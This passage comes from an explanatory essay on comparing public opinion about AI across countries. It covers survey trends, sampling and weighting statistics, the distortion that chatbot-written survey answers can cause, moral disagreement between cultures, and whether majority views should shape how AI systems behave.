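Comparing the effect in different countries is harder still, because people discussed the issues only with others from their own country. In the five-country forum, they spoke English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. If Nigerians became more cautious than Turks, the cause could be a difference in outlook or a few persuasive speakers in the Nigerian groups. Having several groups in each country reduces the influence of any one speaker.

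### Year-to-year changes in level and order

Ipsos has asked about AI every year since 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the percentage of people across all the surveyed countries who agreed with each statement about products and services that use AI:

| Year | More benefits than drawbacks | Make me nervous | Make me excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52% | 39% | not available |
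| 2023 | 54% | 52% | 54% |
| 2024 | 55% | 50% | 53% |
| 2025 | 59% | 52% | 53% |

Nervousness about AI rose by 13 points in one year and then barely changed. ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 may explain much of the rise, although the set of countries surveyed has also changed over the years. An AI company that relied on the 2022 figure would have greatly underestimated public nervousness a year later.

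Expectations about people's own jobs hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. In both years, 11% thought AI was very likely to replace their job within five years and 56% thought this unlikely.

Countries' rankings on optimism about AI have been steadier than their levels of optimism. Stanford HAI reports that the regional pattern in 2025 resembled those of earlier years, with South-East Asian countries consistently among the most optimistic.

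Belief in AI's benefits grew between 2022 and 2025 by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. The average rise was 9 points, and no country was more than 4 points from it. Most of the change was therefore common to all four countries, and a common change raises their scores without altering their order. These are examples of countries where optimism increased, so their changes are probably more alike than those in a random selection of countries would be. Even so, Germany gained 7 points on Britain in three years, enough to overtake it if Britain had led by less than that.

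A single country's answers can also change a lot, as India's did when nervousness there rose by 14 points in a year. If 30 countries were spread evenly over 45 points, a 14-point rise would move a country past about nine others. A company that ranked markets by nervousness in 2024 would have needed to recheck India in 2025.

News reports tend to pick out the largest change, and some large changes are due to chance. With 500 interviews in a country each year and answers near 50%, the change from one year to the next has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 / 500), or about 3 points. If opinion had not changed in any of 30 such countries, the largest apparent rise would still typically be 6 or 7 points, which is far smaller than India's rise.

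Pew Research Center has fewer international figures to compare. Its *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found more concern than excitement about AI across 25 countries, and its 2026 survey of 37 countries found the same overall. American concern rose two points in the year to June 2026, which is within the margin of error.

The international medians from the two Pew surveys aren't directly comparable, because the surveys covered different sets of countries. Suppose concern is 20%, 30%, 40%, 45% and 50% in five countries, giving a median of 40%. If the pollster adds two countries with 15% and 25% the following year, the median drops to 30% even though concern hasn't changed in any country. A fair comparison would use only the countries that took part both times.

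Building a trend from different pollsters' surveys is even riskier. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 more than 60% of South Koreans expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, whereas in Pew's 2026 survey about 70% or more expected job losses. Different questions and samples are a likelier explanation for this gap than a reversal in South Korean opinion within a year.

### Seven rounds of the Global Dialogues

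The Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in decisions about AI, runs the Global Dialogues. It asks people around the world about AI about every two months, much more often than Pew or Ipsos. According to the project's *Global Dialogues*, participants come from Prolific and spend 15 to 60 minutes in an online session. The organisers repeat some questions to track changes in opinion.

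The Collective Intelligence Project's published totals conflict. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, while its year-end review, *Democracy and AI*, reports six rounds in 2025 with more than 10,000 people. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists 971 to 1,280 people per round, which adds up to about 7,500 over seven rounds.

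Some results recurred across survey rounds. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that in three rounds people trusted AI chatbots more than the companies that make them. In the 2025 index, 55% trusted chatbots and about 34% trusted AI companies. The share who thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives rose slightly in each of three rounds between March and August 2025.

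The size of that share is less clear. Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% agreed when asked directly, but the year-end review gives 58% for almost the same statement about local elected representatives. In the index, 58% is the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives, a different question. Reading 37% and 58% as a trend would therefore suggest a sharp loss of faith in democracy that these figures don't establish.

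Hadfield and Konya, the former of whom works at the Collective Intelligence Project, measured how well the samples match the world's population. They sorted people into groups by country, gender and age and calculated

representativeness = 1 − ½ Σ |share of sample − share of population|

A perfect match scores 1. The Global Dialogues averaged 0.34, so about 66% of the sample would have to belong to other groups to match the world. Even a perfectly planned sample of 1,000 could reach only 0.79, because so many of the groups are small.

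Weighting can correct for such mismatches, but it makes the results less precise. The loss is

design effect = Σ (share of population)² / (share of sample)

If half the population is rural but only 10% of the sample is, weighting the sample to match the population gives a design effect of 0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9, or about 2.8, so 1,000 interviews have an effective sample size of only about 360. For the Global Dialogues, Hadfield and Konya estimate that a typical round of about 1,075 people has an effective sample size of 189 after they weight it by country, gender and age and allow for gaps in coverage.

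With 189 people, the margin of error is about 7 points, or about 10 for a change between two rounds. A slight rise over three rounds could easily be chance. The gap between trust in chatbots and trust in their makers is about 21 points and appeared repeatedly, so it is much less likely to be chance.

National trends are out of reach, because each round has about 18 people per country. Imagine that true national figures have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that nobody changes their mind between two rounds. The expected correlation between the two sets of national results is

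10² / (10² + sampling variance)

With 500 people per country and answers near 50%, the sampling variance is about 5 and the correlation is 0.95. With 18 people, the variance is about 139 and the correlation is 0.42, so the order of countries would look unstable even though opinion had not changed.

Hadfield and Konya find that the World Values Survey covers fewer countries than the Global Dialogues, about 40 per wave compared with about 59, and scores only 0.20 for global representativeness. But a typical wave has about 57,600 interviews, which gives an effective sample size of about 5,700 after weighting. This makes it far better for comparing the countries it includes.

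Each 2025 round of the Global Dialogues was also a snapshot and did not follow particular people over time. The organisers planned to add panels of repeat participants in 2026, which would let them measure how often individuals change their answers.

### What different samples can show

People choose whether to visit the Moral Machine or accept an interview from Claude, so a later survey could give a different result just because different people took part. Pollsters have more control with commercial online panels because they can set quotas for age, sex and region, but these panels include only people who are online and willing to join.

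This matters most in countries where many people are offline. Stanford HAI describes a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which more than 80% of respondents in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work. In most of North America and Europe, about half did. The Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians as a whole. Data on whole populations instead show more AI use in richer countries.

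The two datasets measure different things, because many Nigerians do not have the kind of job the survey covered. The Melbourne researchers also found that national differences remained after they controlled for age and education. Even so, the two sources lead to opposite conclusions about where AI use is most common.

Online panels can also create false trends as more people gain internet access. Suppose 40% of a country is online and 60% of those people are excited about AI. A year later, another 20% of the population has come online, and 45% of these newcomers are excited. The share of people online who are excited falls from 60% to (40 × 60% + 20 × 45%)/60, or 55%, though nobody has become less excited.

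Survey panels can vary between countries. In a 43-country online survey from 2025, Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in some countries and 500 in others. The youngest respondents were 16 in most countries but 21 in Singapore, and nobody over 74 took part anywhere. The upper age limit excludes a larger share of adults in Japan than in the United Arab Emirates, so the survey may miss more of older people's opinions in Japan.

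The *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* describes an AI survey that the United Nations Development Programme commissioned, with about 1,000 people per country. Most interviews took place by telephone, which can reach people without internet access, but Germans and Americans answered online. If people are more positive when speaking to an interviewer, respondents in Germany and the United States will seem less positive than those in the other countries for that reason alone. A pollster could measure this effect by also telephoning some Germans.

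Probability samples begin with random selection, so researchers know whom they tried to reach, but those people may not answer. In a March 2025 survey of Pew Research Center's American panel, 89% of invited members took part. Pew's cumulative response rate, which also counts people who refused to join the panel or later left it, was 3%. Weighting can correct for differences in age and education between respondents and the other 97%, but not for a general dislike of surveys or technology.

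A survey panel with a constant bias can still measure change quite well. If a panel always overstates excitement about AI by 10 points, the error cancels out when researchers compare one year with the next. Comparisons between countries will still be off unless the panels in those countries have the same bias.

### Answers written by AI

Paid online surveys have a further weakness, because a respondent can let a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. If a share *b* of the answers come from chatbots, then

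reported share = (1 − *b*) × share among humans + *b* × share among chatbots

Suppose 50% of people in each of two countries support a rule, and chatbots support it 90% of the time. If chatbots write 5% of the answers in the first country and 25% in the second, the survey will show 52% support in the first and 60% in the second. If chatbots write the same share of answers in every country and answer the same way everywhere, they will instead make countries look more similar than they are.

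Traditional attention checks offer little protection against answers generated by language models. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, one check asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, when one of them would gain no years of life and was certain to reject it. This catches people who click without reading, but a current language model would easily choose the other patient.

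Chatbots could also make respondents look more consistent. If humans change their answer 32% of the time and chatbots never do, a panel in which chatbots write a quarter of the answers will show changes only 24% of the time. The formula for random error would then give an *e* of 0.14 instead of the humans' 0.20. A new version of a popular chatbot could instead change many respondents' answers at once, which might look like a sudden shift in public opinion.

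Pollsters can look for this by asking some people the same questions face to face. If an online panel shows a large change in opinion and the face-to-face interviews do not, they should check who is answering online, and whether all the respondents are people, before they report that opinion in a country has changed.

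## How much of the remaining difference is a difference in moral values?

People in two countries may still answer questions about AI differently after a pollster has ruled out bad translations, answering habits, unusual samples and answers written by chatbots. They may hold different values, or they may share values but differ in what they believe about AI, how much they trust the organisations that run it, or what they stand to lose from it.

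### Most of the disagreement is inside countries

The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a long-running collaboration in which research institutes ask people in many countries the same questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed ISSP answers from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. One question asked how worried people were that machines and AI would take over many human jobs within ten years. Two others asked how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car and having a robot operate on them.

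In the average country, about 60% of people were worried about jobs. The figure was 82% in the Philippines and roughly 43% in Finland, which was near the bottom. Yet only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country.

These results are compatible. The between-country share of variance, also called the intraclass correlation, is

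between-country share = country variance / (country variance + individual variance)

Bautista and colleagues used a logistic model, which replaces each percentage with its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). By convention, the individual variance in such a model is π²/3, or about 3.29. For a between-country share of 6%, the country variance must therefore be 0.06/0.94 × 3.29, or 0.21, which makes the standard deviation 0.46. A typical country at 60% has log-odds of 0.41. One standard deviation below and above that gives

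0.41 − 0.46 = −0.05, or 49% worried

0.41 + 0.46 = 0.87, or 70% worried

About two-thirds of countries would fall between 49% and 70%. Finland would be 1.5 standard deviations below the typical country and the Philippines 2.4 above it, which is not unusual for the lowest and highest of 29 countries.

A national average is still a poor predictor of any one citizen's answer. Two people from a country where 60% are worried give the same answer 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If one person comes from the country where 49% are worried and the other from the country where 70% are, they give the same answer 50% of the time. Someone guessing whether strangers are worried would be right about 60% of the time by always guessing yes. Knowing each stranger's country would raise that to only about 62%, because the best guess changes only in the few countries where most people are not worried.

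National totals can still matter a great deal. If Finland and the Philippines each held a referendum on slowing automation and people voted according to how worried they were, the two countries would get opposite results.

The 5% to 7% figure is approximate because some of the variation within countries comes from people answering inconsistently. In the project that Rehren describes, people's ratings of moral dilemmas in two sessions correlated at 0.66. If answers to the ISSP questions were equally inconsistent, about a third of the variation within countries would come from inconsistency, and removing it would raise the between-country share from about 6% to about 9%.

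Other errors make countries look more different than they are. The institutes used different survey methods, and their fieldwork ran from late 2022 to early 2026, which includes the year when nervousness about AI rose 13 points in the Ipsos surveys. Correcting either kind of error would not come close to making nationality the main source of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also found wide differences within countries when people chose between chatbot replies.

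The ISSP questions measure attitudes, so differences in values can account for only part of the 5% to 7%. The answers to the three questions give some indication of how large that part is. If a general value such as keeping humans in control explained a country's answers, people there should be wary on all three questions. Filipinos were the most concerned on all three. But Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars and close to average on robotic surgery. The Japanese and South Koreans were unusually comfortable with both driverless cars and robotic surgery. Familiarity with particular machines could explain much of this pattern.

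### Neighbouring countries are not separate pieces of evidence

Researchers usually try to explain national differences by looking for a national characteristic that correlates with them, such as wealth or individualism. The Moral Machine team did this with its country scores. Standard statistical tests treat each country as an independent case, but neighbouring countries exchange ideas, and related countries inherit languages, religions and laws from common ancestors.

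Suppose that people across Latin America are hopeful about AI and that incomes there are very unequal. The region's twenty or so countries are then closer to one observation linking inequality to hope than to twenty separate ones, because the cause could be anything else those countries share.

A rough formula shows how much evidence such a sample contains. If *n* countries fall into regions of *m* countries each, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ measure how closely countries in the same region resemble each other on the two characteristics, then

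effective number of countries = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*₁*r*₂)

If 30 countries are divided into six regions of five, and countries within a region have a resemblance of 0.7 on both characteristics, the effective number of countries is 30/2.96, or about 10. A correlation of 0.5 would be statistically significant with 30 independent countries, where the threshold is about 0.36. With 10, the threshold is about 0.63, so the same correlation could easily be due to chance.

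In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated 236 nations with two characteristics that had no causal connection. When nearby nations strongly resembled each other on both characteristics, ordinary regression found a connection in up to 77% of simulations, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Adjusting for continent, a common remedy, reduced the rate to 35%. A model that used the distances between nations to estimate how similar they should be reduced it to 23%.

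Values are especially likely to be similar among nations with shared ancestry. The researchers estimate that shared ancestry, measured by how closely countries' languages are related, accounts for roughly 50% of national variation on the scale from traditional to secular values and 80% on the scale from survival to self-expression values. Yet only 8% of the highly cited articles on cultural values that they reviewed controlled for such links. When they reanalysed 12 published correlations with better controls, six were compatible with no relationship at all. Four of the six correlations involving values held up, a better result than for those involving economic development. The researchers reanalysed only the simplest version of most of these correlations, so they do not claim to have refuted the original studies.

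Other scholars object to making such controls the default. In a published reply, Claessens's team answers that most studies don't attempt them at all. But the controls can also remove real cultural effects. If several countries inherited a religion that makes their people wary of AI, adjusting for shared ancestry will remove part of that religion's effect. It seems best to report the correlation with and without the controls, and to be suspicious of one that disappears when countries are compared only with their neighbours.

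### People with the same values can give different answers

A woman in Manila and a woman in Helsinki might both think that everyone should be able to earn a decent living. The first works in a call centre, supports her parents and would get little help if she lost her job. The second is a nurse who could count on generous unemployment benefits. If only the first says she is very worried about AI, the difference comes from their economic stakes, and a pollster would be wrong to report it as a difference in values.

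Experience and knowledge also affect attitudes to AI. GovAI's review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI?*, reports that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, although they can be more concerned about particular risks. If familiarity with AI differs between countries, attitudes will differ too, even if people's values are the same.

Politics also accounts for part of the gap between richer and poorer countries. Using nationally representative surveys from 47 countries, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) conclude in *Democracy and AI Acceptance* that democracy partly explains why people in emerging countries are more accepting of AI. People in a democracy may hear more public criticism of technology companies, for instance, while people under an authoritarian government may hesitate to criticise a technology that it promotes. Neither explanation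 would require a difference in moral values.

To work out how much of a gap trust explains, a researcher has to measure trust and worry in the same people. Suppose that in every country 40% of people who trust their institutions are worried about AI, compared with 60% of those who do not. If 70% of people in country A trust their institutions but only 30% in country B do, the shares who are worried are

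country A: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%

country B: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 60% = 54%

Trust alone produces a gap of 8 points. If the observed gap were 20 points, trust would account for 40% of it. The remaining 12 points could come from values, but also from job security, news coverage or anything else the researcher had not measured, so it would be a mistake to label them all "culture".

This calculation requires data from within each country as well as comparisons between countries. *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence* (Rice and Wu, 2025) examines both in 20 economies, looking at how institutional trust, support for science and use of science news shape opinion, and at differences between the economies.

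Even a careful adjustment for trust can mislead, because trust may depend on values. Someone who thinks people should respect authority will probably trust a ministry of health more readily. Adjusting for trust would then remove some of the value difference the researcher was looking for.

Values shape attitudes to AI to some extent. *What governs attitudes towards AI* reports on surveys of 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers about six uses of AI. Individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology were all important influences. The benefits people expected from AI affected their views on using it but not on governing it.

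If that last result holds outside the United States, questions about regulation may measure national differences in values better than questions about enthusiasm, since expected benefits would distort the answers less. But the answers would also depend on trust in the government that would do the regulating, which is unusually low among Americans. There does not seem to be a good estimate of how much of the worldwide variation these factors explain together, so it is impossible to say how much remains for values to explain.

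### Would moral disagreement survive agreement on the facts?

Philosophers have long argued about a more general version of this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) cites the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature because "the same thing is thought bad by one person and good by another".

Today this argument is directed at moral realism, the view that moral questions have objective answers that careful inquiry can discover. Critics argue that if realism were true, people's moral views should gradually converge, as scientific views tend to. Since they have not, the critics conclude that either there are no such answers or people have no reliable way of finding them. Realists reply that much apparent moral disagreement has other causes, such as ignorance, self-interest, poor reasoning or different circumstances.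 They expect most of it to disappear among people who are rational, impartial and fully informed.

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) tried to find real disagreements that would not disappear. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, describes two of their main examples. The first is research by Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen on white Americans. Southerners were more likely than Northerners to regard a man's violent response to an insult as "extremely justified". The research also compared employers' responses to two fictitious job applicants. One had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, and the other had stolen a car when his family was in need. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the first applicant, while Northern employers treated the two alike. Doris and Plakias argue that Southerners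 gain nothing economically from being quick to fight, and that the two groups seem to agree about what counts as an insult.

The other example is closer to an experiment on AI values. Researchers gave Chinese and American undergraduates a story about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. The authorities do not know who did it, but unless they punish somebody at once, there will be a riot and many people will die, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese students tended to say it was right and to hold the townspeople responsible.

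The researchers also asked factual questions, such as whether the innocent man would suffer and whether a riot would cause suffering, and found no significant differences between the two groups. Few surveys about AI include such a check. But this kind of check covers only the beliefs researchers think to ask about. The students might still have disagreed about how likely the deception was to be discovered, or whether officials who frame one man would frame others.

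Critics doubt that either example shows a fundamental disagreement. Fitzpatrick reports that some suspect Southerners are just more willing to forgive violence. He adds that the Chinese students seemed to recognise a wrong against the innocent man, because they blamed the townspeople. Both groups may value individual liberty and social harmony but weigh them differently. Fitzpatrick's main objection is that most everyday moral judgements are quick and intuitive. Many realists think people discover moral truths by patiently adjusting their principles and their judgements of particular cases until the two fit together, so quick judgements are weak evidence of what people would conclude after careful inquiry.

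The philosopher Mark Alfano reaches a similar conclusion about cultures in general. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, he thinks that in most moral disagreements between cultures, either the two sides weigh shared values differently or one side doesn't know relevant facts. But *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* treats honour as a set of rules for contests over prestige that is radically different from liberal morality. It argues that this supports pluralism, since honour's principles are plausible in some settings.

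A difference in how people weigh the same values may not threaten moral realism, but it would matter a great deal to an AI company. If people in two countries all care about privacy and safety but rank them in opposite orders, they will want a chatbot to respond differently when a user hints at violence. In Schwartz's theory, a survey of values should measure how people rank them against one another. If a company instead learned that its users were misinformed, it could explain how its product works before changing a default.

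### Knobe and his critics on whether cultures judge alike

Experimental philosophers study intuitions, the immediate judgements people make about imaginary cases. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, Knobe (2019) argues that odd patterns found in one group repeatedly appear in others. He cites 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696 participants.

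Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, accuse Knobe of cherry-picking. They list 100 studies by 205 researchers that do report differences between groups. These studies have over 40 million participants in total, but Stich and Machery acknowledge that this figure is misleading because three very large studies account for nearly all of it. The other 97 have a little over 93,000 participants.

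The total of 40 million participants is also too high. The list shows 39.61 million for the Moral Machine, which matches the number of decisions that visitors made. About 2.3 million people made those decisions, so the 100 studies had just under 2.9 million participants.

Neither list can show how common cultural differences are, because the studies in each were chosen because their results point the same way. Many of the 100 studies concern personality, gender, age or training in philosophy rather than nationality. A difference can also be statistically significant but tiny. For example, if 50% of 10,000 people in one country and 52% of 10,000 in another approve of an act, the two-point gap is nearly three times its standard error.

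In his reply, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepts that there are real differences but thinks the similarities are more striking. His best illustration is a study of eight cultures by Erin Robbins and colleagues. When a leader foresees a side effect but does not care about it, Americans tend to say the leader caused it intentionally if it is harmful, but not if it is helpful. In some cultures where the story was about a High Chief, people showed the opposite pattern.

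Robbins's team suspected that the chief was the reason, so they gave some participants in Samoa and Vanuatu a version with a commoner instead. Those participants were much less likely to say that the commoner had helped people intentionally. The gap came largely from deference to chiefs, so people's general idea of acting intentionally may well be similar everywhere.

Questions about AI could easily produce the same confusion. People in one country may be more willing to let "the authorities" use facial recognition because they think differently about privacy or about the authorities. A difference in values can remain even after researchers find the explanation. Respect for chiefs is a value, so Robbins's team found that the cultures differed in a value other than the one the story first seemed to test.

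Knobe's argument is weaker for morality than for the abstract topics he mostly discusses. He suggests that intuitions about knowledge or free will may vary little because adults seldom teach children about them, whereas parents often talk explicitly about morality and religion. The Moral Machine results give some support to both sides, since visitors leaned the same way almost everywhere, but more strongly in some places than in others. Stich and Machery give a long list of demographic differences, but they say that next to nothing is known about how stable such differences are.

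### What a difference in values should look like

A value applies to many cases, so if two countries differ in a value, the difference should appear beyond the original survey question, and researchers can test whether it does. The tests in the table assume that the gap has already persisted across wordings, translations, samples and dates.

| What to change or check | Example | If the gap disappears or the link is missing |
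|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the same facts | State how often the system makes mistakes, then ask whether people believe it | People disagreed about what AI does |
| Replace the machine with a person | Ask about a nurse as well as a care robot | The gap was about technology |
| Change who is in charge | Let a hospital, a company or a ministry run the system | The gap was about trust |
| Use unrelated cases | Test privacy at work, at home and in medicine | The gap belonged to one story |
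| Look inside each country | See whether people who hold the value more strongly answer as predicted | Something else about the countries explains the gap |

Suppose a care robot notices that an elderly man has stopped taking his medicine. In country A, 70% of people think it should tell his daughter even if he objects, compared with 45% in country B. When researchers replace the robot with a human nurse, the figures are 68% and 48%. The gap of 25 points then divides into

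gap with a human nurse = 68 − 48 = 20 points

extra gap with a robot = 25 − 20 = 5 points

Most of the disagreement is about families and privacy, and would exist without the robot. If the gap had been only 3 points with a nurse in place of the robot, we would have been wrong to say that people in the two countries disagree about family duties in general.

People in country A may, on average, put more weight on family duty, but that does not prove that family duty explains their answers. Assuming that it does is a common error, and comparing people within each country guards against it. If those who care most about family, as measured by Schwartz's portraits, were no more likely than others in their country to want the daughter told, the cause would probably be something else, perhaps that daughters in country A usually manage their parents' medicines.

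Chinese people were less willing than Americans to sacrifice one person for five in the trolley problems, even in random samples, which makes this one of the better candidates for a real difference. But in the story about the framed man, Chinese students were more willing than Americans to sacrifice an innocent person to save many. A general reluctance to sacrifice individuals for the greater good cannot explain both results. The samples were different, and the results about the framed man came from unpublished data, so chance or selection could be responsible. Or people in China may distinguish more sharply between a private individual who takes a life and officials who are trying to keep order. To test this, researchers would have to vary only who makes the decision in the story.

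### From what a majority wants to what an AI should do

Even if a national difference in values passed all these tests, it would not follow that an AI system should act differently in each country. A survey can show that 70% of people approve of something, but concluding that it is right requires a further premise, such as that the majority's view determines what is right.

It is hard to accept that majority opinion settles what is right in a country. If it did, a campaigner who opposed the majority would be wrong by definition until she persuaded enough people. A stable majority might also want a recruitment system to reject members of an ethnic minority, but its stability would not make this fair. Disagreement between countries also does not prove that there is no right answer. Enoch argues in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism?* that disagreement does not undermine the view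 that there are moral truths.

A more modest claim is that a majority is evidence about what is right. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if each person independently has a 55% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority of 1,001 people will be right about 99.9% of the time. But if each person has a 45% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. The result also depends on people judging independently, and people who went to the same schools and watch the same news do not. A country's agreement on a question about AI is therefore much better evidence when people understand the technology and have heard opposing arguments.

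Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that knowing public attitudes helps developers meet society's expectations and helps policymakers write regulations.

The democratic argument for giving people an equal say over AI systems does not depend on the majority being right. These systems increasingly affect people who never chose to use them, and those people disagree about how the systems should behave, so somebody has to decide. If a company's staff decide alone, they impose their values on millions of others with an equal claim to be heard. Giving people an equal say treats them as equals even when some of them lose, and it makes those in charge answer to the people who live with the results.

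But a survey is a poor substitute for a democratic decision. Respondents don't have to hear the other side or take responsibility for the outcome, and the organisation that pays for the survey chooses the questions. Democracies also have courts that protect minorities and elections that let people change their minds. A democratic use of public opinion would keep those protections, so that a majority could choose between acceptable options but not vote away other people's basic rights.

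National majorities are not always the right groups to consult. If a chatbot setting divided people the way worry about jobs does, with 60% preferring one option in a typical country, a single worldwide default would suit about 60% of users, and a separate default for each country would suit about 62%. The gain would be larger in a country like Finland, where the share would rise from 43% to 57%. Letting each person choose would suit almost everyone who changed the setting.

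Individual choice works for matters such as how blunt a chatbot is, where the user bears most of the consequences. But self-driving cars need a shared rule, because pedestrians cannot choose the settings of the cars around them. The people who use the roads have a strong claim to help write that rule.
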